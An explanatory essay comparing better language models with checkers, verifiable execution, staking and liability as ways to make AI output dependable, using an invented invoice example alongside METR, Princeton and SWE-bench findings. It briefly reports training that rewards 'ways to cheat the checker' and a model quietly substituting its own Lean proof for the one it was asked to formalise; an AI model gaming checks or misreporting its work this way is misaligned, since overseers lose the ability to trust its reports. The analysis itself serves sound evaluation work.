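# Making AI output dependable: verification, error detection and liability compared with better models

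## Two ways to make AI output dependable

AI systems built on language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) sometimes give wrong answers, and a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one. Anyone who wants to act on the output, for example by paying a bill or merging code, can deal with this in two ways. They can use a model that makes fewer mistakes, or they can assume the model will keep making them and add safeguards: a check that catches wrong answers before anyone acts on them, evidence of which model produced an answer, or an arrangement for who pays when a wrong answer gets through.

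Take an invented service that decides 10,000 supplier invoices a month, either approving or refusing payment. It gets 3% of its decisions wrong, and each wrong decision that gets through costs the company $500. So 300 errors cost $150,000 a month. (All the figures are made up for the sake of the arithmetic.)

The 3% is the *error rate*, the share of outputs that are wrong for the task before anyone checks them. A *checker* is a program, another model or a person that judges an output. Its *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it flags; the rest are missed errors. Its *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that it flags. A buyer needs both numbers, because a checker can catch every error by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

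Suppose the company adds a checker with an invented catch rate of 80% and an invented false alarm rate of 5%. The checker flags 240 of the 300 wrong decisions and misses 60, which cost $30,000. It also flags 485 of the 9,700 correct decisions. About two thirds of the flagged decisions are therefore correct, but a reviewer has to spend hours checking them. Those hours are part of the *verification cost*, the money and time needed to establish whether an output is right.

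If every flagged error gets fixed in time, the monthly loss is

N × e × (1 − c) × L

where N is the number of decisions, e the error rate, c the catch rate and L the loss per missed error. A better model lowers e. A better checker raises c. A contract that makes the provider pay changes none of the four terms directly, only whose money it is (though a provider who has to pay may well start working on e and c).

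### What each asks, and of whom

Improving a model is work for its developer, who has the training data and the computers. The buyer can only choose a model and wait for a better one. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025) argue that language models produce confident falsehoods partly because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as an exam does when a blank answer scores nothing. If that's right, part of the fix is for the people who write the tests to change how they score them, and buyers have little influence over that.

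Checking AI output is the job of whoever uses it or runs the market where it is traded. They have to define what counts as an error, find a checker that can detect it, keep paying for that checker and handle the outputs it flags. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how AI agents should delegate work to one another, recommends that whoever delegates a task divide it into pieces small enough for the available checks to judge.

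A company can do both, but both come out of one budget, and each lowers the value of the other. At a 3% error rate, the hypothetical checker saves $120,000 a month. If a new model halves the error rate to 1.5%, the checker is harder to justify, because it saves only $60,000 and raises slightly more false alarms, since there are more correct decisions to flag. With the checker already in place, the new model saves $15,000 a month instead of $75,000. Using both would bring the monthly loss down to $15,000 if the checker still catches 80% of the better model's errors. It may catch fewer, because the errors a better model still makes may be the ones that are hard to spot.

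A team that expects next year's model to fix a problem also has little reason to focus on building a check for it this year.

### Right answer, right computation, paid-for harm

The second strategy involves three different jobs: detecting a wrong answer, proving which computation someone ran, and making someone pay for the harm. Proposals often treat them as one job, but an example shows how they differ. A supplier bills $1,700 for an order priced at $1,200, and the service approves the invoice.

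- The company had also sent the invoice to two models from other makers. One of them objects, and a clerk stops the payment. That is detection. The company still has no idea whether its provider ran the model it advertised, and had all three models agreed, the company would have lost the $500 itself.
- Or the provider supplies proof that the model named in the contract read this invoice and answered "approve". The proof is sound. Anyone who runs the model again gets "approve" again, and $500 too much goes out of the door.
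- Or nobody checks anything and nobody knows which model ran, but the contract obliges the provider to cover overpayments. An accountant finds the overcharge at the end of the year and the provider pays up. The answer was wrong the whole time.

Real systems also take these partial forms. Naik (2024), in *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation*, tested detection alone. He had one model write 78 questions with answers for India's civil service examination, and his experts judged 57 right and 21 wrong. Three models then answered each question separately, and an item passed only if all three agreed. Of the 45 that passed, 43 were right, so the share of correct answers rose from 73.1% to 95.6%. The catch rate was therefore about 90% (19 of 21) and the false alarm rate about 25% (14 of 57). Naik's table of outcomes swaps the 19 and the 14, but only the order given here fits his count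 of wrong answers and the accuracy scores he reports.

Naik's test was small and used models from 2024, and the improvement meant losing a quarter of the good answers. He reached two of the three models through their makers' consumer apps and the third through a reseller, so he had to trust the vendors about which model had replied. No one owed compensation for the two errors that passed.

Proof of computation, or *verifiable execution*, is evidence that a stated model ran on a stated input. It addresses a different worry, described in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), that a customer who pays for a large model on a stranger's machine may get the output of a cheaper model or an answer stored from earlier. *EigenAI* (2026) presents one design for providing this evidence. A customer or rival can dispute an output, and a committee then reruns the query on secured hardware and votes on whether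 the result matches the original byte for byte.

A match shows that the provider was honest about the computation, but not whether the invoice was good. The field's vocabulary makes this easy to miss. In *VeriLLM* (2025), an "incorrect inference" is one that departs from the prescribed execution, for instance because the provider cut the model down to save money. Tomašev and colleagues write that cryptographic verification offers "mathematical certainty of correctness", and then describe proof that a program ran correctly on a given input. A faithfully executed model can still misread a purchase order. People who work on photographs and documents have long had separate words for the two questions. In *Holding the Line*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, authentication means confirming that an item is what its owner claims it is, which doesn't establish whether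 its contents are true.

A *stake* is money that a provider or checker deposits and can lose, and *slashing* is taking part or all of it after a proven fault. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) describes the design that EigenAI, VeriLLM and similar networks share. Providers post a stake and serve answers quickly, their answers are re-run at random, and they lose stake when a re-run doesn't match. The *audit rate* is the probability that a given output is re-run. *Liability* is the duty, by law or contract, to pay for harm that an output causes.

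Slashing differs from liability in who gets paid and what triggers the penalty. In EigenAI, the slashed money goes to the challenger and the committee that did the re-run. A customer who acted on the bad output but didn't challenge it gets nothing, however large the loss. The penalty is triggered by a mismatch between two runs, so a provider who honestly runs the agreed model keeps the whole stake even if the answer is wrong, as it would with the $1,700 invoice.

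### What "protocol level" means

A company that reviews its own model's answers can do so however it likes, and can stop whenever it likes. It may check every invoice in January but only one in twenty in March, when the clerk is on leave, and its suppliers and customers won't know.

A check is at *protocol level* when it belongs to the rules by which all parties exchange outputs and payments, so that no single user can skip it. The plainest example is a draft standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly, on which small programs can hold money and move it by fixed rules). Under the scheme that Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, set out, a job runs like this:

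1. The client names an evaluator and, once the price is agreed, locks the fee in the program.
2. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it. The client can no longer take the money back at will.
3. The evaluator, and nobody else, marks the job complete or rejects it. On completion the program pays the provider; on rejection it refunds the client.
4. If the deadline passes without a ruling, anyone can trigger the refund.

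So no provider gets paid until an evaluator has accepted the work, but the rules can't guarantee that the evaluator checked it. The evaluator may be the client, a third party or another program, and Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious one "can complete or reject arbitrarily". The draft contains no procedure for disputes. If the evaluator does nothing, the provider goes unpaid for finished work, and an error found after completion doesn't affect the outcome. Even a justified rejection returns only the fee, which for deciding one invoice would be a tiny fraction of the $500 at risk.

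Other proposals include less in the shared rules, or set different ones. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), another Ethereum draft, provides common registers in which agents can record their identity, customers' feedback and the results of checks. Developers choose how much assurance to require based on the stakes of the task, which could be anything from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. The draft does not cover payment. Tomašev and colleagues would treat a task as done unless the client objects within a set period and posts a bond to back the objection. A panel can then decide who gets the deposit. This rule would also be part of the protocol, but most outputs might go through without an independent check.

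Networks also differ in which of the three jobs their rules cover, so "verified" can mean different things on different networks. According to *HadAgent* (2026), validators on Bittensor try to judge quality by scoring the outputs that others produce, and these scores are subjective. On Ritual, nodes can use secure hardware or cryptography to prove that a computation ran as claimed.

### Who argues for which

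Builders of verification networks such as Mira expect checking and responsibility to become the scarce goods. CoinDesk reports that Mira's nodes earn tokens for agreeing with the consensus on a claim and risk their stake if they keep deviating from it. Some economists also expect this scarcity. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that human capacity to verify will limit growth once producing output costs next to nothing. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray quotes Catalini calling the business that follows "liability as a service".

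Developers on the other side expect better models to remove most of the errors, and with them much of the need for machinery around the model. *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Latent Space's interview with Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, includes an argument against relying too much on "scaffolds and routers", the code that engineers wrap around a model to steer it or to choose between models. That argument covers more than checks. Both sides have a financial interest, since OpenAI sells models and the networks sell checking.

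OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that models can avoid confident falsehoods by declining to answer when they are unsure, but that their accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. For the invoice service, that would mean fewer wrong approvals, but also some invoices that the model declines to decide. A person would have to decide those, and an error rate that counts only wrong answers would leave them out.

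## Measuring the error rate and what a better model does to it

The 3% error rate for the invoice service was made up for the example. A real company has to measure its own error rate. Published test scores are a poor substitute because they come from other people's tasks.

### Measuring error on one's own task

Companies usually measure the error rate on a labelled sample. They pick past invoices at random, ask people who know the business to decide each one without seeing the model's answer, and count how often the model is wrong.

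A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Six errors in 200 invoices is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.4% (a 95% confidence interval). At 10,000 invoices a month and $500 an error, the monthly loss could be anywhere from $70,000 to $320,000. To have an 80% chance of telling a 3% model from a 1.5% model, the company needs roughly 1,500 invoices per model, or fewer if it tests both on the same invoices. If a model makes no errors in n decisions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so it takes around 3,000 correct decisions in a row to show that it errs less than once in a thousand.

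The labels can be wrong too. τ-bench tests AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions) by having them act as an airline's customer-service staff. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous request. The agents' measured accuracy rose markedly without those 24 tasks.

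One run per invoice isn't enough either. The same model can decide the same invoice differently on different days, even with its deliberate randomness switched off, because rounding and server load slightly change its calculations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models X and Y each get 80% of decisions right. X gets the same 80 invoices in every 100 right each time, and the same 20 wrong. Y gets any given invoice right in four runs out of five. Their accuracy is identical, but they need different remedies. With X, the company can find out what the 20 invoices have in common and send that kind to a clerk, and running X again is useless. With Y there is no such group, but five independent runs will include at least one right answer 99.97% of the time, so a company that can recognise the right answer can simply keep it. (All five runs will be right only 33% of the time.)

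Real models fall somewhere in between. For example, the nonprofit METR, which tests AI agents, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on about another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Errors also differ in size. The loss formula in the previous section used one figure, L, for every missed error, but paying a fake supplier $80,000 loses far more than approving a bill with a $3 rounding mistake. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks, but one fails by misnaming folders and the other by permanently deleting documents. Adding up losses is therefore better than counting errors. A random sample of 200 invoices will probably miss an error that occurs once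 in a thousand, so the company should also test dangerous cases chosen deliberately and keep those results out of the average.

Finally, a model may decline to decide. Here are invented results for two models on 1,000 invoices:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 970 | 30 | 0 |
| Declines when unsure | 952 | 8 | 40 |

The model that always answers has higher accuracy than the one that sometimes declines, 97.0% to 95.2%, but it makes nearly four times as many errors. The company needs separate counts of correct answers, errors and declined invoices, because a wrong approval costs it $500, while a declined invoice takes a clerk a few minutes.

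### Why models guess

Most tests of language models don't separate the three counts, because they give zero for both a wrong answer and a blank. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, partly blame confident falsehoods on this reward for guessing. A model that is 10% sure of an answer earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Developers tune their models to do well on such tests, and a model that never guesses will score lower than an otherwise similar model that always guesses when unsure.

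A different scoring rule changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k). With k = 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The invoice company could set its own threshold in the same way. Suppose a clerk's review costs $20 and a wrong decision costs $500. The model should then decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 4%.

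Kalai and colleagues think the main benchmarks that determine leaderboard rankings need to change their scoring, because adding a few better-scored tests won't be enough. Among the benchmarks that *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) discusses, only WildBench gives partial credit for uncertainty, and even its marking guide suggests a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with small fabrications.

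Scoring may explain why false answers survive, but they start earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. A proof in OpenAI's paper turns any such model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and an error otherwise. The proof shows that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice this classifier's rate of mistakes, less some terms that are usually small. So where nothing in the data separates true from false, as with birthdays, the model has to produce falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This extends a result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling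 it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

The proof is narrower than it may sound. It covers models that match the statistics of their training text, and a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors at all. Nothing in it stops a developer from training the guessing out afterwards. An invoice service also mostly reads figures from the page instead of recalling rare facts, so the 20% doesn't carry over to it. (Models do make mistakes about text right in front of them. DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten separate trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered two or three.)

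Confidence scores from later models are a better guide to their errors, but only in part. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Recent models, Anthropic's Claude models in particular, have better *calibration*, meaning that their average confidence is much closer to their actual success rate than it used to be. But a company deciding which invoices to send to a clerk needs *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would score 0.5. In the results table of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate of the 15 agents completes 80.0% of tasks but has a discrimination score of 0.54, the joint lowest in the table. Even if such an agent's average confidence correctly implied that it fails about one task in five, its individual scores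 would barely help the company find the failures.

### How errors add up over many steps

The invoices are separate jobs, so a mistake on one doesn't spoil the next. But when an agent handles a whole purchase, from finding a supplier to booking the payment, a mistake at one step can ruin the whole job. If every step must succeed, and each does so independently with probability s, a job of n steps succeeds with probability sⁿ. A 100-step job therefore succeeds 36.6% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 90.5% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable.

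This is also an argument for better models. An agent that gets 99% of steps right can take 69 steps before its chance of finishing without an error drops to a half. At 99.9%, it can take 693. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of job the agent can do, so an improvement barely visible on single steps can make a long job feasible.

The steps in a real job are seldom independent. Errors tend to cluster on hard jobs, which makes the formula underestimate the success rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that nine jobs in ten are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and one in ten is hard, with 9.1%. The average is still 1% per step, but about 81% of 100-step jobs succeed, because most of the errors fall on jobs that would fail anyway. One error can also cause others, which makes the formula overestimate the success rate. An agent that misreads the currency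 in step 3 will do the next 97 steps on wrong amounts. Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after long ones went badly off course.

Recovering from errors matters at least as much. If the system detects 90% of its bad steps and redoes them successfully, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 36.6% to 90.5%. A model that made a tenth as many errors would achieve the same result. One way to detect bad steps is to have several models vote at every step. But recovery only works if the failure shows up in time and someone can undo it, as with a bug caught by a software test. A payment to the wrong account may be noticed too late and be impossible to reverse.

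### The case for a better model

Some of that noticing can happen inside the model, which is probably the best argument for the capability strategy. Developers now train models heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, the program marks each one as a pass or a fail, and reinforcement learning makes the choices that led to passes more likely. The model can learn to check its work this way without being shown how, because attempts in which it happens to run the tests or redo a sum pass more often. Training also strengthens whatever else helped attempts pass, sometimes including ways to cheat the checker.

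A model that tests its own work can find a mistake partway through a job and repair it before continuing, while a checker at the end can only accept or reject the finished answer. If self-testing generalizes to new tasks, the model can also repair mistakes on tasks for which the buyer never built a check.

There is good evidence that newer models fail less. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Its tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon at 50% success as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

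The Princeton results show the same pattern on customer service and general office tasks. The 15 agents tested, built on models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, range in accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0%. The least accurate agent broke a rule, for instance by charging a customer the wrong amount, in about 33% of tasks, while the most accurate did so in about 1%. Companies care about this kind of error, and it fell without an outside checker.

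It is less clear how far this extends beyond checkable work. The work behind METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

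Models have improved most on tasks that a program can check. Buyers could most easily have added a check to those same tasks anyway, which weakens the case for relying on better models.

### From half the time to most of the time

A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, a rate few companies would accept. METR also publishes an 80% horizon. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortened its horizon by a factor of at least five.

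Some of that gap arises because risk compounds over longer tasks. If a model had the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32). A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of a little over five hours. The measured value is lower, as we would expect if the model fails some fairly short tasks however often it tries.

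A model that succeeds on four tasks in five still has an error rate of 20%. METR gives no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR finds its horizons by fitting a logistic curve that predicts success from task length. Extending that curve to 99% for Mythos Preview gives about four minutes, but this estimate is unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for tasks that take a person between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time needed has almost no bearing on how hard the task is for an AI. A horizon in that range is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do.

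The longer horizons are uncertain for a different reason. METR's suite has too few tasks hard enough for the best models to fail, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

METR finds that the 80% horizon is growing too, on a very similar trend to the 50% horizon, and expects the same at higher success rates. If horizons keep doubling about every four months, a fivefold gap between the two means a delay of nine or ten months, and a buyer who can wait that long might reasonably do so.

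The objection is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks penalize mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. He argues that the length of real research task the models could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Those are one company's figures for one kind of work over a few months, but they are closer than test results to what a buyer wants to know.

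### Measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues think that accuracy, even when measured well, leaves out much of what people mean by "reliable". They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and split them into twelve measures. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the ranges come from Princeton's table of 15 agents.

| Dimension | What they measured | Range |
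|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions and similar cost across five runs | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request | 0.84–0.99 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | 0.77–1.00 |

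The outcome score for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The preprint's lower scores still circulate but are out of date, because its faulty formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results. For safety, the group weights violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity and takes the worst one in each task. It leaves safety out of the overall reliability score because a good average could hide a rare but disastrous violation.

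The overall score averages the other three dimensions, and it has risen only a little over 24 months of model releases. It has improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and file handling. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable. Larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a task. Most agents handle tool crashes well, but some have trouble when a user rewords the request.

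The headline comparison probably overstates how far reliability lags behind accuracy, though. The least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks but still scores 0.69 for reliability, partly because it fails so consistently, and that leaves little room for the score to rise. The most reliable agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect score, compared with 0.31 for the least accurate one. Its shortfall is smaller by a factor of 2.4, while its error rate is lower by a factor of 3.3, so reliability still trails accuracy, but not by an enormous margin. The study also covers only two tests, with one set of tools for each, and relies on a language model to judge rule-breaking.

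In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons they could be wrong. One is that reliability could keep improving in a straight line, which would make agents perfectly reliable in about three years. They doubt this because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Another is that accuracy could get so high that the pattern of the remaining failures stops mattering. For agents that act alone in high-stakes settings, they put that point between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they don't think agents built on language models are on track to reach it.

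How much this matters depends on the size of the loss. At 99.9% accuracy, the invoice service would make ten wrong decisions a month and lose $5,000, and the company might accept that and run it without a checker. The company would still need those 3,000 labelled invoices to find out that the service was that accurate.

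## Choosing a check for each kind of output

Deciding whether to approve an invoice involves several questions, such as whether the total matches the order, whether the goods arrived, and whether $400 for "urgent handling" was reasonable. A program can answer the first from the company's records, but the last takes judgment. A check is stronger if a pass leaves less room for error, and the strongest checks apply to the fewest questions. It makes sense to give each question to the strongest check that can handle it.

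### Formal proof

A formal proof is an argument written in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. In Lean, a programming language built for this, the theorem and its proof are both code, and the code compiles only if each step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. A reader can therefore know that the theorem holds without trusting whoever wrote the proof, or even understanding the proof.

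At least one major result by an AI system has passed this check. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved a problem about 90 years old by showing that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean version. According to the company, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalize and verify it, which added about a fifth to the running time.

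However, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the written proof and the Lean version don't match. For example, the written proof bounds a function at one point using four extra derivatives, while the nearest Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. The three mathematicians claim that the Lean code is no evidence for the written proof, but they don't say that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

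The same paper shows how this can happen with a much simpler example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). Bastounis and his co-authors gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that used the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors instead. An AI that translates a proof into Lean keeps revising its code until it compiles, and nothing in that process compares the result with the original argument. So a buyer who gets a machine-checked answer with a written explanation can rely on the answer but should treat the explanation as unchecked.

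An error in a formal proof is easy to spot because the code doesn't compile, but an error in the theorem's statement is harder to spot because a valid proof can still establish something other than what was intended. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of conjectures written in Lean, asks contributors to correct incorrectly formalized statements.

Much AI mathematics has no formal proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*,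 but other accounts credit outside experts. Lean would reject a proof containing a sign error that breaks the argument, but as the polynomial example shows, the accompanying paper could still contain such an error.

Nobody knows yet how many errors remain. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority of results, which have no Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

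### Proof-carrying output

An invoice decision isn't a theorem, but a company can turn it into one if its payment rule is exact enough. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose *proof-carrying output*, in which an AI system returns each answer together with a proof that the answer obeys a published rule. Their own examples are tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendations. For invoices it might work like this:

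1. A named authority, say the finance department, publishes a rule φ that a program can evaluate. φ(x, y) equals 1 if decision y is allowed on inputs x, and 0 if it isn't. One clause might read "approve only if the total is no higher than the price on the order".
2. The people responsible for the inputs sign them digitally. The purchasing manager signs the order, the supplier signs the invoice and the warehouse signs the delivery note.
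3. The AI returns its decision with a formal proof that φ(x, y) = 1. A separate program, the validator, checks the proof.
4. Before paying, the company records a cryptographic commitment on a ledger to which anyone can add but from which nobody can delete. The commitment fixes the query, the rule, the decision, the proof, the validator's version and the time without revealing them. The company shows the proof only in an audit.

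Under this rule, there is no valid proof for approving the $1,700 invoice against the $1,200 order. Unlike a proof alone, the ledger also prevents the company from later denying what it decided or claiming to have used a different rule.

Avni and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't prove that the inputs are authentic or that the rule is right. A warehouse worker can still sign for 40 boxes when 30 arrived, and if finance forgot to forbid paying the same invoice twice, the AI can correctly prove that the second payment complies. They also exclude free prose, so the proof doesn't cover the argument about urgent handling.

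For a rule this simple, the proof adds little because the validator could evaluate φ directly. Proofs are more useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, or when the claim covers all future cases, such as "this payment program never pays more than the order price, whatever the invoice contains".

Claims of that second sort are the main argument for formal guarantees. A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including rare ones and those a fraudster designs, while a test covers only the cases somebody ran. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, showing through tests alone that an error rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion correct decisions in a row, more than almost any company could run. For software that runs a power station, that's a serious reason to want proof. AI is also reducing the labour of writing proofs, which is the main obstacle.

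Most tasks, however, have no complete specification. Nobody can write one for a good legal memo, for example. When a system acts in the physical world, a proof applies to a mathematical model of that world, and someone has to compare the model with reality by ordinary means. I think a partial specification is still worth having. A company that can't define a good decision about an invoice can still define an overpayment and rule it out, but the guarantee then covers only that one kind of error, and the company needs other checks for the rest.

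### Program tests and rules

The first of those other checks is usually a test, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. Rules can check data in a similar way, for instance by confirming that the lines of an invoice add up to its total. Both take little effort to run but more to write, and passing them shows only that the output was right on the points someone thought to test.

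A test that rejects correct output is harder to notice than one that accepts wrong output, because people discover the wrong output later, in use, while a rejection looks like the model's mistake and usually gives them no reason to look further. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each from a real bug report, that developers widely used to compare models. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests and succeeds only if the fix passes all of them. Many of these tests rejected correct fixes, even though three experts had independently reviewed every task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

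By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had stalled at around 80%. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six software engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faulty tests or descriptions. In 49 of the 82, the tests checked for details that the task didn't require. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests covered features that weren't in the description.

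The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. If the other 362 tasks are all sound, about 16% of the full set is faulty. The 59.4% is also not a false alarm rate, because a faulty test can still accept some correct fixes.

Passing could be misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken as well. A company that relies on tests should therefore have someone read samples of both the failures and the passes.

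### Comparison with a source

The next kind of check compares the output with a record independent of the model. For invoices, accountants use a three-way match, in which the order, the delivery note and the invoice have to agree. This would have stopped the $1,700 invoice at almost no cost. Software can similarly look up whether a cited paper exists, whether the quoted sentence appears in it and whether the journal has retracted it.

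Checking output against a record shows only that the two agree. False alarms are easy to investigate because a clerk can compare the two figures side by side. But if the record is wrong, as when an order contains the wrong price, the output will match it and the error will go unnoticed.

People sometimes use a language model to check whether a paper has been retracted or flagged as problematic, when a database lookup would do it better. Rambler's *ChatGPT игнорирует научные опровержения*, a Russian news report, describes an experiment with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Researchers took 217 papers that a public database lists as retracted or problematic and had the model assess each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the problem, and the model rated 190 of the papers highly. A search of the same database would have flagged all 217, since the papers were chosen from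 it. Newer models that search the web may well do better, but this check doesn't need a model. The lookup does depend on good records, and Debora Weber-Wulff of HTW Berlin points out that journals and universities often fail to mark retracted work.

### Another model as the judge

Some questions need a reader, such as whether a contract clause covers the urgent-handling fee. A second model can read the contract for every invoice, far more cheaply than a lawyer. But a pass shows only that the second model accepted the answer, and it may make the same errors as the first.

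A model's wrong verdicts are hard to spot because it can justify them as fluently as its right ones. Melissa Lee of Monash University asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the more spectacular of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. The model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the model caught a real error or raised a false alarm.

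A model judge is more useful when it has to cite specific evidence for each objection. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which lemma they were worried about, and in under four minutes it identified the page, the lines of code and the two numbers that differed, which they could then check by hand. The invoice company could likewise require every objection to take a form like "line 3 charges $400 and the contract lists no such fee". A clerk can dismiss a bad objection of that kind in seconds, so even a mediocre judge is useful. This doesn't help when the judge misses an error, because there is no objection to check.

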